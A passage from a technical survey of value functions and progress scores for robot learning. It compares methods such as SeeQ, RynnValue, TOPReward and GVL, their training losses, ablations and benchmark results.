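To condition the value function on language, the instruction needs an embedding too. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a third network, ξ(l), with a similar contrastive loss so that each instruction's embedding matches those of the final states in recordings with that instruction. If ξ(l) is close to ψ(g), it can replace ψ(g) in the inner product. This is an approximation, because the derivation covers one goal state at a time and many states satisfy an instruction such as "put the spoons on the towels".

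Myers and colleagues trained a policy by imitation on the same embeddings, rather than using the product as a value function. This improved performance by more than 40% across 13 real-robot tasks, mostly ones that combine familiar steps in new ways.

An earlier system did use embeddings of images and text as a value function. Ma, Liang and colleagues, in *LIV* (2023), defined the value of a camera image o for an instruction l as

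V(o, l) = cos(φ(o), ψ(l))/(1 − γ),

where the cosine measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. LIV combines two losses. One is contrastive and matches the last frame of each video, g, with the video's description. The other orders the earlier frames:

L_order = (1 − γ) E[−V(o₀, g)] + log E[exp(V(o, g) + 1 − γV(o′, g))]

The first term raises the value of the opening frame, o₀. The second term penalises a frame o whose value exceeds −1 + γV(o′, g), where o′ is the next frame. This bound is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a reward of −1 per step. Ma and colleagues derive this loss from a method for learning the optimal value function, although the videos show only what particular people did.

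LIV was trained on 90,000 video segments of people working in kitchens. On videos of robots, which were not part of this training, the match it computed between image and instruction often improved as the task advanced. In one video, the match worsened while the robot lifted a hat unnecessarily high before putting it on a bottle. Because the kitchen videos contain no record of actions, LIV learns V but not Q, so an agent that uses it must also predict where each action leads.

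### Best-of-N steering

If the recordings include actions, a Q-function learned from them can directly score the actions a policy proposes. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) introduced this to general-purpose robot policies in a method called V-GPS. The robot either executes the highest-scoring action, as in SeeQ, or samples one of the proposals with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). A smaller β favours higher-scoring proposals more strongly.

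The Q-function can be used without access to the policy's parameters, but the policy's proposals have to vary. If each proposal independently has a 20% chance of being good, a set of eight contains at least one good proposal 83% of the time, and the Q-function then has to score a good one highest.

Nakamoto and colleagues trained one Q-function on 45,000 demonstrations from one type of robot and 130,000 from another. They treated the last three steps of each demonstration as successful. Their loss adds a penalty to the TD loss to counter the overestimation of untried actions:

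L = ½ E[(Q_θ(s, a, l) − y)²] + α(E[max(Q_θ(s, aπ, l), Q^μ(s, aπ, l))] − E[Q_θ(s, a, l)])

Here a is the recorded action and aπ is an action sampled from a policy. The penalty, with weight α, lowers the estimates for sampled actions relative to recorded ones. The maximum stops the penalty from pushing an estimate below Q^μ, the value under a reference policy. The resulting Q-function is meant to describe the best behaviour that the recordings support.

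On a real robot, steering raised an existing policy's average success rate over six tasks from 24% to 44%. Success on "put mushroom on cloth" rose from 35% to 70%, largely because the robot stopped letting go too early, while success on a sweet potato task rose only from 30% to 35%. In simulation, the same Q-function improved the averages of five different policies by between 1 and 16 percentage points, although some individual tasks got worse. Nakamoto and colleagues report that the Q-function had limited ability to handle entirely new objects or language, and they suggest using larger networks and more varied data.

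### SeeQ: valuing one subtask at a time

SeeQ follows this suggestion using a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It also addresses the weakness of TD over long tasks. Each action in SeeQ is a burst of movement lasting about a second, so each TD update carries information back by one second. The reward at the end of a two-minute task therefore has to pass through about 120 estimates to reach the start. If each estimate lost 1% of the value, only about 30% would be left.

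Singh and colleagues shorten this path by dividing each recording into subtasks with written descriptions. Let l̃ be the current subtask. Its reward is 1 when the subtask ends and 0 otherwise. For a burst of H steps, the training target is

y = Σ γʲ r_l̃(sₜ₊ⱼ) + γᴴ (1 − I) Q_θ̄(sₜ₊ₕ, a′, l, l̃),

where j runs from 0 to H − 1, and I is 1 if the subtask ends during the burst and 0 otherwise. When I is 1, the last term disappears, so no value passes from one subtask to the next. The action a′ is the best of eight proposals from the policy, which matches how the robot later chooses its actions.

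At run time, the network must generate the description of the current subtask itself. A second loss, weighted at 0.1, trains it to do this by reproducing the descriptions that come with the recordings.

Singh and colleagues first trained the network on about 40,000 recordings of 131 two-armed robot tasks. They then finetuned it (trained it further) separately for each of four test tasks, using the same recordings they had used to finetune the policy. They ran 24 trials per condition, with the same starting arrangements and instructions for every model.

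| Task | Recordings for finetuning | Successes, policy alone | Successes, with SeeQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a T-shirt on a hanger and hang it up | 386 | 10/24 | 22/24 |
| Put a lid on a food container and close its four flaps | 447 | 10/24 | 15/24 |
| Pack the requested groceries into boxes | 473 | 9/24 | 17/24 |
| Separate toy bricks and sort them into trays by colour | 97 | 5/24 | 10/24 |

The average success rate rose from 35.4% to 66.7%. The gains on the lid and the bricks are small enough that chance could explain either one alone, but all four results improved. The grocery requests named combinations of objects that were not in the finetuning data, so the robot had to follow new instructions. In the grocery and brick tasks, however, a person signalled when the policy should move on to the next subtask, although the Q-function determined this without human input.

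### Which part of SeeQ matters?

Singh and colleagues compared several training methods on two of the tasks, with the same type of network and the same recordings.

| Training method | Reward for | Behaviour assumed after the first burst | Shirt | Groceries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | – | – | 10/24 | 9/24 |
| Monte Carlo | whole task | recorded | 9/24 | 10/24 |
| TD | whole task | best of eight | 12/24 | 9/24 |
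| SARSA | subtask | recorded | 13/24 | 10/24 |
| SeeQ | subtask | best of eight | 22/24 | 17/24 |

Twelve successes in 24 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 69%, so the first four rows can't be ranked. SeeQ's 22 successes on the shirt imply a rate of at least about 74%, which is clearly better than the results in those rows.

The last two rows differ only in the action used for the TD target, so the best-of-eight target accounts for the rises from 13 to 22 and from 10 to 17. The whole-task Monte Carlo values also fluctuated sharply even when the task was progressing smoothly. Whole-task TD values were persistently too low in pretraining and stayed almost flat for most of one long recording.

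Shortening the task did not help by itself. When Singh and colleagues kept the subtask rewards but removed the written descriptions, the robot hung up the shirt in only 8 of 24 trials. Training the network to write the descriptions, but not using them to estimate the value, gave 15 successes, and doing both gave 22. The descriptions may help because similar images can belong to different subtasks. When one subtask ends, the value should drop to the starting value of the next. In one recording, this drop took one frame with the descriptions as input and 4 to 24 frames without them.

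Pretraining on robot recordings was just as important. Without it, the same vision-language model reached only 8 of 24, while a much smaller network trained only on the shirt task reached 16. The model without robot pretraining also responded less to changes in the proposed action and more to changes in the image, and a Q-function that barely responds to the action cannot choose well among eight proposals for the same image.

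SeeQ needs a person or another model to divide the recordings into subtasks, and the right division is not always clear, especially when the robot is recovering from a mistake. If the network outputs the wrong subtask, it scores actions for the wrong goal. An action with a high value for the current subtask can also be bad for the task as a whole.

### RynnValue: seconds to completion

RynnValue instead learns from timestamps, without TD updates. Huang and colleagues collected more than 7,000 hours of recordings of robots, simulated robots and people. They divided long recordings into subtasks where annotations allowed it, which gave 3.09 million segments with about 223,000 different instructions. The target at each moment is the number of seconds left in the segment. Half of the targets are under 12 seconds, but the longest is 636 seconds.

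With squared error, long recordings would dominate training, because an error of 60 seconds counts 3,600 times as much as an error of one second. RynnValue therefore predicts probabilities for 256 fixed times. These lie close together where targets are common, with 119 of them in the first ten seconds, and far apart at the long end. A target between two of the times is split between them. For example, if there were entries at 10 and 11 seconds, a target of 10.3 seconds would become a probability of 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With q_b for these target probabilities and p_b for the network's predictions, the loss is

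L_abs = −Σ q_b log p_b.

The predicted time is the average of the 256 times, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

Two further losses train the network to estimate the time between frames and to write a short assessment of the video. The assessment describes what happens, then states whether this matches the instruction and whether the task succeeded. Huang and colleagues also took measures to stop the network from inferring the time from the order or spacing of the frames.

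RynnValue was tested on the same kind of ranking task as Robometer, using 976 recordings from six sources outside the training data. The RynnValue paper reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.704 for RynnValue and 0.655 for Robometer, the best model trained on comparisons between attempts. RynnValue scored higher on four of the six sources and lower on two, so its lead depends on the mix of robots and tasks.

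Huang and colleagues also emphasise that RynnValue scores more than twice the 0.292 of a model trained only on progress scores, but predicting seconds accounts for only a small part of that difference. The other model is a reduced version of Robometer, which differs from RynnValue in its data and design as well as its target. When Huang and colleagues trained their own network on normalised progress instead of seconds, it scored 0.667.

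The variety of the data mattered more than the amount. Adding more recordings of the same tasks soon stopped reducing the error on unseen tasks, while adding recordings of different tasks kept reducing it.

### What RynnValue does for robots

Huang and colleagues used RynnValue, without finetuning it, on four new two-armed tasks, such as moving a steak from a pan to a plate with a spatula, with 20 trials per task. They used the negative of the predicted time as the potential Φ in a shaping term like the one in Fu and colleagues' experiments, and added that term to a reward based on human judgements of success.

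| Source of the shaping term | Training on fixed recordings | Training with new practice |
|---|---|---|
| RynnValue | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Robometer | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| None | 22.5% | 48.8% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because three of the four tasks had varied starting positions in the tests after new practice.

Removing the training segments that RynnValue scored as poor raised the average success rate of a policy trained by imitation from 35.0% to 42.5%. However, success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to 0%. The filter may have removed useful segments of this task because the outside cameras did not show how well the gripper held the box.

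Like LIV, RynnValue takes images but no actions, which limits its use for best-of-N steering. Huang and colleagues used a policy that generates four candidate movements and a predicted video of each outcome, and RynnValue scored the videos. On two tasks, this raised the average success rate from 67.5% to 80.0%, compared with 72.5% when Robometer scored them.

### Recorded timing or temporal differences?

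The main advantage of timestamps is scale, because any recording that ends in success provides a label for every frame, without subtask descriptions, ratings or recorded actions. But these labels also reflect the demonstrators' pace and habits. For example, if careful people hold a mug by the handle and move slowly, while hasty people hold it by the rim and move fast, the labels favour the rim, even when the robot would move at the same speed with either grip.

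Without TD learning, a value function can still improve a policy far beyond the behaviour in some data, although Singh and colleagues argue that it cannot. The coin-tosser's values in the corridor rise steadily towards the red door, so an agent that always moves to the higher-valued neighbour walks straight there. In general, if the values are accurate, choosing the best action by the value of the recorded behaviour gives a policy at least as good as that behaviour. Singh and colleagues' claim does hold for the two recordings of the red door, because a Monte Carlo value cannot combine half of one attempt with half of another.

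Further practice can extend this improvement. Xia and colleagues trained a value function on normalised progress, without TD, and used it to choose which actions their policy learned from. After three rounds of 500 new attempts, with people stepping in to correct the robot, success at inserting the chip rose from 46% to 86%. The robot could also insert the chip at the first try, which the people controlling it seldom managed. A policy that learned from all the corrections, without this filter, got worse. Values based on recorded progress can therefore help a robot outperform its demonstrators, provided it can keep practising.

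SeeQ's results, by contrast, come from fixed recordings. They show that a best-of-eight target steers better than a SARSA target when both use named subtasks. This doesn't establish that TD beats timestamps in general, because the Monte Carlo version was trained to predict the outcome of the whole task, while RynnValue's training data often consists of subtasks. Singh and colleagues did not report a Monte Carlo version with named subtasks, which would have separated the effect of TD from the effects of the shorter horizon and the descriptions.

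RynnValue's robot results have a similar limitation. In the training on fixed recordings, its predictions only shaped the reward for implicit Q-learning, which is itself a TD method. Those results show that predicted times help TD learning, not that they can replace it. The steering experiment is better evidence for timestamps alone. On both tasks, the steered policy came within 5 percentage points of one retrained with implicit Q-learning.

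*PF-RL* combines both kinds of target in one value function, along with a contrastive loss that groups successful final states by task. Its TD loss gives extra weight to outcomes that are better than predicted, so the value leans towards the better behaviour in the recordings. A second loss matches the value to the number of steps remaining. In tests on LIBERO, removing the step labels lowered success throughout. Removing the TD loss hurt most on the longest tasks, where Singh and colleagues' whole-task TD had failed. The step labels may explain why TD helped here, because they tie every estimate directly to the recording, so errors build up less from one update to the next.

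## Can a pretrained vision-language model supply the value without further training?

The value functions in the previous section all learned from recordings of people or robots at work. A vision-language model has already been trained on many images and much text, so it might be able to score a robot's situation without that training. Researchers have tried comparing the model's embeddings of images and sentences, prompting it for percentages, and reading the probability it assigns to a particular answer.

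### Comparing an image with a sentence

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a reward function, in a method called VLM-RM. Let s be the embedding of the camera image and g the embedding of a task description, both scaled to length 1. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

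R = s · g

For "a humanoid robot kneeling", this should be highest when the image shows a kneeling robot. But the image's embedding also depends on things that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the background. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction that uses a baseline description of the scene in its ordinary state, such as "a humanoid robot". With b for the baseline's embedding and p for the point nearest to s on the line through b and g, the reward becomes

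R = 1 − ½‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖².

When α is 0, this equals the cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s · g for vectors of length 1. When α is 1, only the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" matters, so a new floor colour that shifts the embedding at right angles to the line has no effect. But the line may miss something important about kneeling, and intermediate values of α usually worked best.

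Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each described in one sentence. One of them watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and for crossing the arms. The robot's round feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg, and hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing. These results did not use the baseline, but in a separate test on kneeling it brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models.

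The method was sensitive to how the simulation looked. The robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% with a better camera angle as well. Model size also mattered, as the robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models and had a 0% success rate with the other three. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, that larger models gave more accurate rewards.

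VLM-RM provides only a reward, so the agent still has to learn a value function from it by trial and error.

### Putting shuffled frames in order

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) aims to estimate value directly. It defines the value of frame t in an expert's recording of T frames as t/T, the progress ratio described earlier. Its method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), gives a general-purpose model the instruction, the opening frame labelled 0%, and 30 frames from the recording in random order. For each of the 30 frames, the model writes a short description and a completion percentage.

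The frames are shuffled because, when they are in order, the model tends to produce steadily rising percentages for any video, whether or not the robot succeeds. Ma and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because their training videos are in chronological order. With shuffled frames, the model has to rely on what each frame shows. The video's first frame stays labelled because a drawer opening and a drawer closing can produce the same set of frames.

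The model receives all the frames together so that it can take its earlier percentages into account when it gives each new one. The Bellman equation makes an ordinary value function's estimates consistent with one another, but nothing in this model's training does the same for estimates made separately.

Most robot recordings have no correct values to compare with, so Ma and colleagues introduced a measure called value-order correlation. It is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the order of the frames in time. For n frames with no tied predictions,

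VOC = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between frame i's place in time and its place when the frames are sorted by predicted value. Suppose a model gives four successive frames 10%, 40%, 30% and 90%. Sorted by value, they take places 1, 3, 2 and 4, so the differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1. Predictions of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% also score 1, since the measure ignores everything except the order.

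With Gemini-1.5-Pro, GVL averaged 0.74 on demonstrations from RT-1, a large robot dataset. When the same model judged one frame at a time, the average was −0.08. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, GVL's median was 0.12. Adding one solved example of the same task to the prompt raised the median to 0.37.

Low correlations are difficult to interpret because they can come from poor data or from refusals and wrongly formatted answers, which are scored as −1. Ma and colleagues take them as a sign of poor data, citing one model's −0.85 on RoboNet, a dataset with many aimless movements. But GPT-4o scored 0.24 on the same dataset, and the two models differed mainly in how often they refused to answer or used the wrong format.

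Ma and colleagues also used GVL to train real robots by imitation, giving more weight to the steps where predicted progress rose most. Over seven tasks with ten trials each, this method did better than ordinary imitation on four, the same on one and worse on two. The two where it did worse, opening a drawer and removing gears, had the lowest value-order correlations, both below 0.2. The overhead camera did not show enough detail to judge progress on either task.

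### The probability of "True"

GVL works much less well with openly available models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models understand the videos well enough but are bad at writing numbers in a required format. Their method avoids written numbers. The prompt contains the video up to time t, a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction l, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and TOPReward uses the one for "True":

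rₜ = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, l)

Suppose this probability is 0.01 at the start of a recording, 0.2 in the middle and 0.9 at the end. The logarithms are −4.6, −1.6 and −0.1. To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale each recording's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, giving 0, 0.67 and 1 here. A failed attempt with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 would be rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1. Telling which attempt went better therefore requires the raw scores, which are also available while the robot is still moving.

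Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed more between successes and failures than that of any other word. They also tried the probability of the instruction itself, which worked less well. They suspect that an apple in the video makes the word "apple" likely, even if the instruction is to peel the apple and nobody has done so.

The table shows the average value-order correlations for TOPReward and GVL on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. The comparison used 20 recordings from each dataset.

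| Pretrained model | TOPReward | GVL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.874 | 0.218 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.525 | −0.019 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.430 | 0.572 |

TOPReward did far better than GVL with the two open models, Qwen and Molmo. With Molmo, GVL scored exactly 0 on most of the datasets, which would happen if the model gave every frame the same percentage or no usable answer. This supports the idea that GVL did poorly because it relies on the model to write out numbers.

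GVL did better than TOPReward with Gemini. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the chat template, the standard text that surrounds a prompt to mark it as a turn in a conversation. TOPReward works best when the model continues the prompt directly, but Gemini's interface always adds a template. To test this explanation, they added templates to the open models' prompts on three sets of their own recordings. The average correlation fell from 0.945 to 0.500 with Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 0.652 to 0.523 with Molmo. A template can therefore lower the correlation enough to account for Gemini's result, but the interface prevents a direct test of Gemini without one.

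Robometer, trained on a million recordings, scored 0.838 on the same datasets. TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.036 higher, but changing the pretrained model affects TOPReward's score much more than that. A larger model does not always improve the score. Qwen3-VL-32B raised it to 0.890 on these datasets but lowered it from 0.942 to 0.864 on Chen and colleagues' own benchmark.

The comparison also uses expert demonstrations, whereas Robometer's training on failed attempts matters most when a robot fails. Chen and colleagues ran a separate test on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, combining TOPReward's scores with the answers to a second prompt. Using Qwen3-VL-8B without further training, the combined score ranked a random success above a random failure 93.9% of the time, about as often as the trained Robometer (93.0%) and more often than GVL with the same Qwen model (72.8%).

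TOPReward also improved imitation learning. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the steps in demonstrations where the score rose, and tested the resulting policies on six real tasks. The robot completed 68% of the subtasks on average, compared with 48% after ordinary imitation, and did better on every task.

### Describing the video before scoring it

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, found that GVL and TOPReward lean towards reporting success. Their own method, also called D&A, divides the work into separate queries to a pretrained model:

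1. Given the instruction and the video, the model lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. Given the list and the video but not the instruction, it describes what the robot does.
3. Given the instruction and the description but not the video, it writes down what the finished task would look like, then scores each moment from 0 to 1 against that standard.

The second query leaves out the instruction because a model given the instruction tends to describe the robot as carrying it out. With Gemini 3 Flash, D&A roughly matched two trained models, Robometer and RoboReward. With GPT-6 Astra, it had the best results on three benchmarks, two of them from the developers of those trained models. Further training is therefore no longer necessary to get the best available scores when judging progress in a finished recording. But D&A describes the whole recording at once, so its score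 for an early moment can depend on what happened later, information that isn't available while the robot is acting.

### Completion so far and success to come

A value predicts the future, while these scores measure how much of the task appears to be done. In the corridor, the statement "the agent has reached the red door" is equally false in cell 0 and cell 3, although their values are 0.656 and 0.9. TOPReward can distinguish the two cells only if the model gives "True" a higher probability when the task looks nearly finished. This happens in most demonstrations, but the method does not tie the size of the increase to the chance of success. If a robot has put away nine cups and smashed the tenth, most of the task looks complete, but it can no longer put away all ten.

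The scores also don't depend on which policy acts next. Suppose two robots told to put a mug on a shelf have each picked one up, and their videos so far are identical. One robot almost always succeeds, and the other drops the mug half the time. Their values therefore differ, but any method that sees only the video and the instruction must give both the same score.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* shows how differently a true forecast behaves. It defines the score pₜ as the probability that a particular policy will eventually succeed, given everything observed up to time t, and proves that

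E[pₜ₊₁ | observations up to t] = pₜ.

On average, then, the forecast does not rise during an attempt. For a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, it starts at 0.9, then climbs to 1 in the successes and falls to 0 in the failures. For a robot that never fails, it is 1 throughout, and value-order correlation is undefined because there is no order to compare. A measure that rewards steadily rising scores is therefore unsuitable for testing this kind of value. (Discounted success does rise, as in the corridor.)

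None of these methods takes a proposed action as input. To use them for best-of-N steering, the robot would therefore need a predicted video of each movement, as with RynnValue, and would have to query the large model about every one. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing actions requires scores that change smoothly and take little enough computation to evaluate for many hypothetical situations. They regard scores from models without further training as a rough guide to meaning, and say these scores usually need further processing before they can serve as rewards.

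Even the amount of work already done can be hard to judge when the current image doesn't show it. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 24 tasks, such as pressing the same button eight times. TOPReward, using the small model Molmo2-4B, was wrong by an average of 31 points out of 100. When the researchers replaced the overall instruction with a hand-written one for the current step, the error fell to 7. Robometer had the same problem despite being trained on robot recordings, and the same change cut its error from 25 to 5. The researchers then used general-purpose vision-language models to identify the current step and check when it was finished, while Robometer estimated progress. This reduced Robometer's error to 9 without further training.

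A pretrained model can also provide a starting point for training a value function. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) uses a vision-language model's progress scores to initialise a value function during the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps. The agent then trains without querying the large model, which saves time and lets the values adjust to what its own policy achieves.

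## Does the learned value respond to the words, or only to the passage of time?

A scorer that ignored both the instruction and the images, and returned only the fraction of the recording that had played, would get a perfect value-order correlation of 1 on a successful demonstration, because its scores would rise with every frame. It would also get 1 for a video of a robot picking up a mug if the instruction were "close the drawer". Chen and colleagues report this correlation for TOPReward but point out that it cannot establish whether a score depends on the instruction.

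A value network can easily learn to track elapsed time and ignore the instruction. If every training recording ends in success and the target is the fraction of time elapsed, then elapsed time alone predicts the target perfectly, and the network can estimate it from cues such as the number of frames it has received. Detecting the problem requires videos paired with the wrong instructions, or videos in which the robot makes mistakes.

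### Scoring every video against every instruction

Chen and colleagues scored finished videos of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions, producing a table of 400 scores. They converted the scores to positive weights, then rescaled the table until every row and column summed to 1 (Sinkhorn normalisation). The test result is the average weight on the 20 correct video-instruction pairs, which is 1 for a perfect scorer. The clock gives every finished video the same score under every instruction, so every cell becomes 1/20 = 0.05. A scorer that responds to the video but not to the words also gets 0.05, because the rescaling removes any overall difference between videos.

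TOPReward, which uses the probability that a pretrained model assigns to the word "True", scored 0.420 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.376 with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Robometer scored 0.149 despite training on a million recordings. In a separate check on 150 successful videos, TOPReward's average log-probability was −1.68 (a probability of about 0.19) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.006) with an instruction from another task, so TOPReward does respond to the words.

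Robometer's 0.149 is harder to interpret because the test depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. A scorer that gives 0.9 to every true pair and 0.3 to every false one always ranks the right instruction first, but if its scores are used directly as weights, each true pair gets only 0.9/(0.9 + 19 × 0.3) = 0.136. TOPReward's scores are logarithms, so a gap of 3.36 means a factor of 29 between probabilities. Weights in that ratio would give 29/(29 + 19) = 0.60. Chen and colleagues do not specify how they converted each model's scores to weights, so the gap between 0.420 and 0.149 may partly reflect the conversion. Counting how often the true instruction gets the highest score would remove the dependence on scale.

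### Three tests with three winners

Liang and colleagues had already run a similar test, in which Robometer did best. RynnValue did best in a later one by Huang and colleagues.

| Developers running the test | Videos and instructions | Measure | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 20 tasks | weight on true pairs, after rescaling rows and columns | TOPReward (0.420) |
| Robometer | random tasks from their own new recordings | weight on true pairs, after rescaling columns only | Robometer |
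| RynnValue | Robometer's protocol, with every model run again | normalised margin of true pairs over false ones | RynnValue (0.79; next best 0.67) |

The figures in different rows are not comparable. Rescaling only the columns can lower a score when some videos get high marks under every instruction. Suppose one video scores 1.0 with its own instruction and 0.9 with the other video's, while the second video scores 0.2 with its own and 0.1 with the first's. Each video scores highest with its own instruction, but the average weight on the true pairs is 0.55 after rescaling only the columns and 0.60 after rescaling both rows and columns.

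The groups also disagree about how well the same models perform on ordinary demonstrations, where no instruction is wrong. Liang and colleagues report a value-order correlation of 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer on their recordings. Chen and colleagues report 0.942 and 0.858 on theirs. Both groups ran TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B. Liang and colleagues calculated the correlation from the values themselves instead of their ranks, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. They describe TOPReward as asking the model a question, whereas Chen and colleagues have the model continue a statement. If Liang and colleagues also added a chat template, that could explain TOPReward's lower score, since a template roughly halved its correlation in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Robometer may have been at a disadvantage in Chen and colleagues' tests, because it was trained on eight-frame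 videos and they gave it 15 frames in at least one comparison.

A test that does not depend on scale gives better evidence that Robometer uses the instruction. Liang and colleagues gave it an instruction and two videos of different tasks, and asked which video fulfilled the instruction better. Over six sets of 500 comparisons, it chose correctly 97.6% of the time. GPT-5 mini, comparing only the final frame of each video, was correct 65.1% of the time. When the two videos showed the same task and differed in how well it was done, Robometer's accuracy fell to 82.5%. However, these choices come from the output that compares two videos, while a robot in training receives the separate progress score.

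Robometer's training included pairs of videos of different tasks. Half of these pairs came from a single dataset, so that the model could not detect a mismatch from the laboratory's appearance. When Liang and colleagues left such pairs out, the average gap between the final scores of successes and failures shrank from 0.32 to 0.26. They did not report the matching test for that version, though it would have directly measured the effect on the model's response to instructions.

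All of these tests are also easier than they might appear. If one video shows a towel and another a keyboard, a scorer can match them to "fold the towel" and "press enter" by recognising the objects, without checking what the robot did. "Open the drawer" and "close the drawer" would be harder to distinguish because they involve the same scene and objects. Chen and colleagues also scored only finished videos, so a detector of completed tasks could get a perfect score even if it could not detect whether an unfinished attempt was going well.

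### Hiding the clock from RynnValue

RynnValue predicts the number of seconds left until the task is complete. Huang and colleagues identified several ways it could do this without interpreting the images, and they changed the training to block each one.

If eight frames come at two-second intervals and the last one shows the finished task, the correct values for the seconds remaining are 14, 12, 10 and so on down to 0. A network can learn this pattern from each frame's position in the sequence. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled frames at irregular times.

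When frames are in chronological order, later ones are closer to completion, even if the gaps between them are irregular. Half of the training sequences had their frames in random order, and the rest moved mostly forward with occasional steps back.

After each frame, the network has a group of special inputs called value queries, from which it computes the time remaining. If a query can use the results of earlier queries, the network can extend their trend and produce a smooth curve whatever the new frame shows. Huang and colleagues blocked these connections during training. They also stopped later frames from using earlier queries, since the same information could otherwise have reached new queries through those frames.

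In 10% of the samples, the instruction was replaced with one from another recording. For these samples, the network was trained to output text indicating that the video did not match the instruction and that the task had not succeeded.

The table shows how removing parts of the method affected RynnValue's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts, as measured by Kendall's τ.

| Version | Kendall's τ |
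|---|---|
| Full method | 0.704 |
| Frames always in chronological order | 0.159 |
| Frames at regular intervals | 0.207 |
| No estimate of the time between frames | 0.578 |
| Value queries not isolated | 0.611 |
| No text output | 0.622 |

The first two changes removed most of the model's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones. This is strong evidence that a network will rely on elapsed time if it can, even with 7,000 hours of training data. Isolating the value queries matters less, and only during training. When Huang and colleagues let the queries use earlier ones again at run time, τ rose from 0.646 to 0.704. They suggest that the earlier queries carry useful context about the attempt, but caution that ranking attempts by their final scores doesn't show whether the estimates for individual frames have improved.

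These figures concern the response to the images, while the response to the instruction depends on a different part of the training. When the instruction was wrong, Huang and colleagues could not supply a correct number of seconds, because a robot folding a towel is not any particular time away from having closed a drawer. They therefore left the time prediction out of the training loss for those samples. The samples trained the network to write "no" in its text output, but never directly trained it to predict a longer time.

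In the ranking tests, a "no" replaces the predicted time with a score of −100, far below any score the time alone would normally produce. If the matching test used the same rule, RynnValue's 0.79 may come more from the yes-or-no answer than from the predicted seconds. A robot that uses only the seconds as its reward would not benefit from that answer. Removing the text output lowered τ to 0.622, but this also removed the video descriptions and the judgements of success, so the effect of the wrong instructions can't be separated from theirs.

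### Progress through errors and recovery

Value-order correlation also penalizes a model for correctly tracking a setback, such as a robot dropping something and picking it up again. Suppose the true progress at six moments is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with the drop after the third. A model that predicts all six numbers exactly gets a correlation of only 0.71, because its scores don't always rise over time, while the clock gets 1 even though its scores don't reflect the drop at all.

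ReSTEP, a benchmark from October 2026, corrects this by comparing the predictions with a target that can fall. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 3,156 recordings of a two-armed robot doing two jobs. In one, the robot turns parcels to show their labels and then pushes them away. In the other, it picks up medicine bottles, shows their codes to a camera and puts them in a basket. The annotations mark the stages of each job and the frames in which something goes wrong, such as when the robot drops an object or closes its gripper on nothing. On the six moments above, this kind of comparison gives the exact model a score of 1 and the clock a score of 0.71.

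To construct the target, Wang and colleagues give each stage a fixed share of the total progress and let progress rise steadily within the stage. During an error, progress falls at the rate at which it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. It then rises at the rate needed to reach the stage's final value when the stage ends. For example, if progress has been rising by 0.01 per frame and stands at 0.4 when a 20-frame error begins, it falls to 0.2. If the stage ends 60 frames later at 0.5, progress rises by 0.005 per frame after the error. The rate of the fall is a convention, so a bottle that rolls under the table and one that lands back in its bin lower the target equally if the errors last equally long.

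Wang and colleagues also trained a model called REMORA for this benchmark. It keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. Similar images can belong to different stages, so these probabilities may have several peaks. REMORA chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate, which keeps the estimate from jumping between stages but still allows it to fall. On the bottles, using this rule instead of taking the median of the same probabilities cut the average error from 6.0 to 3.3 percentage points and raised the rank correlation with the target from 0.870 to 0.959.

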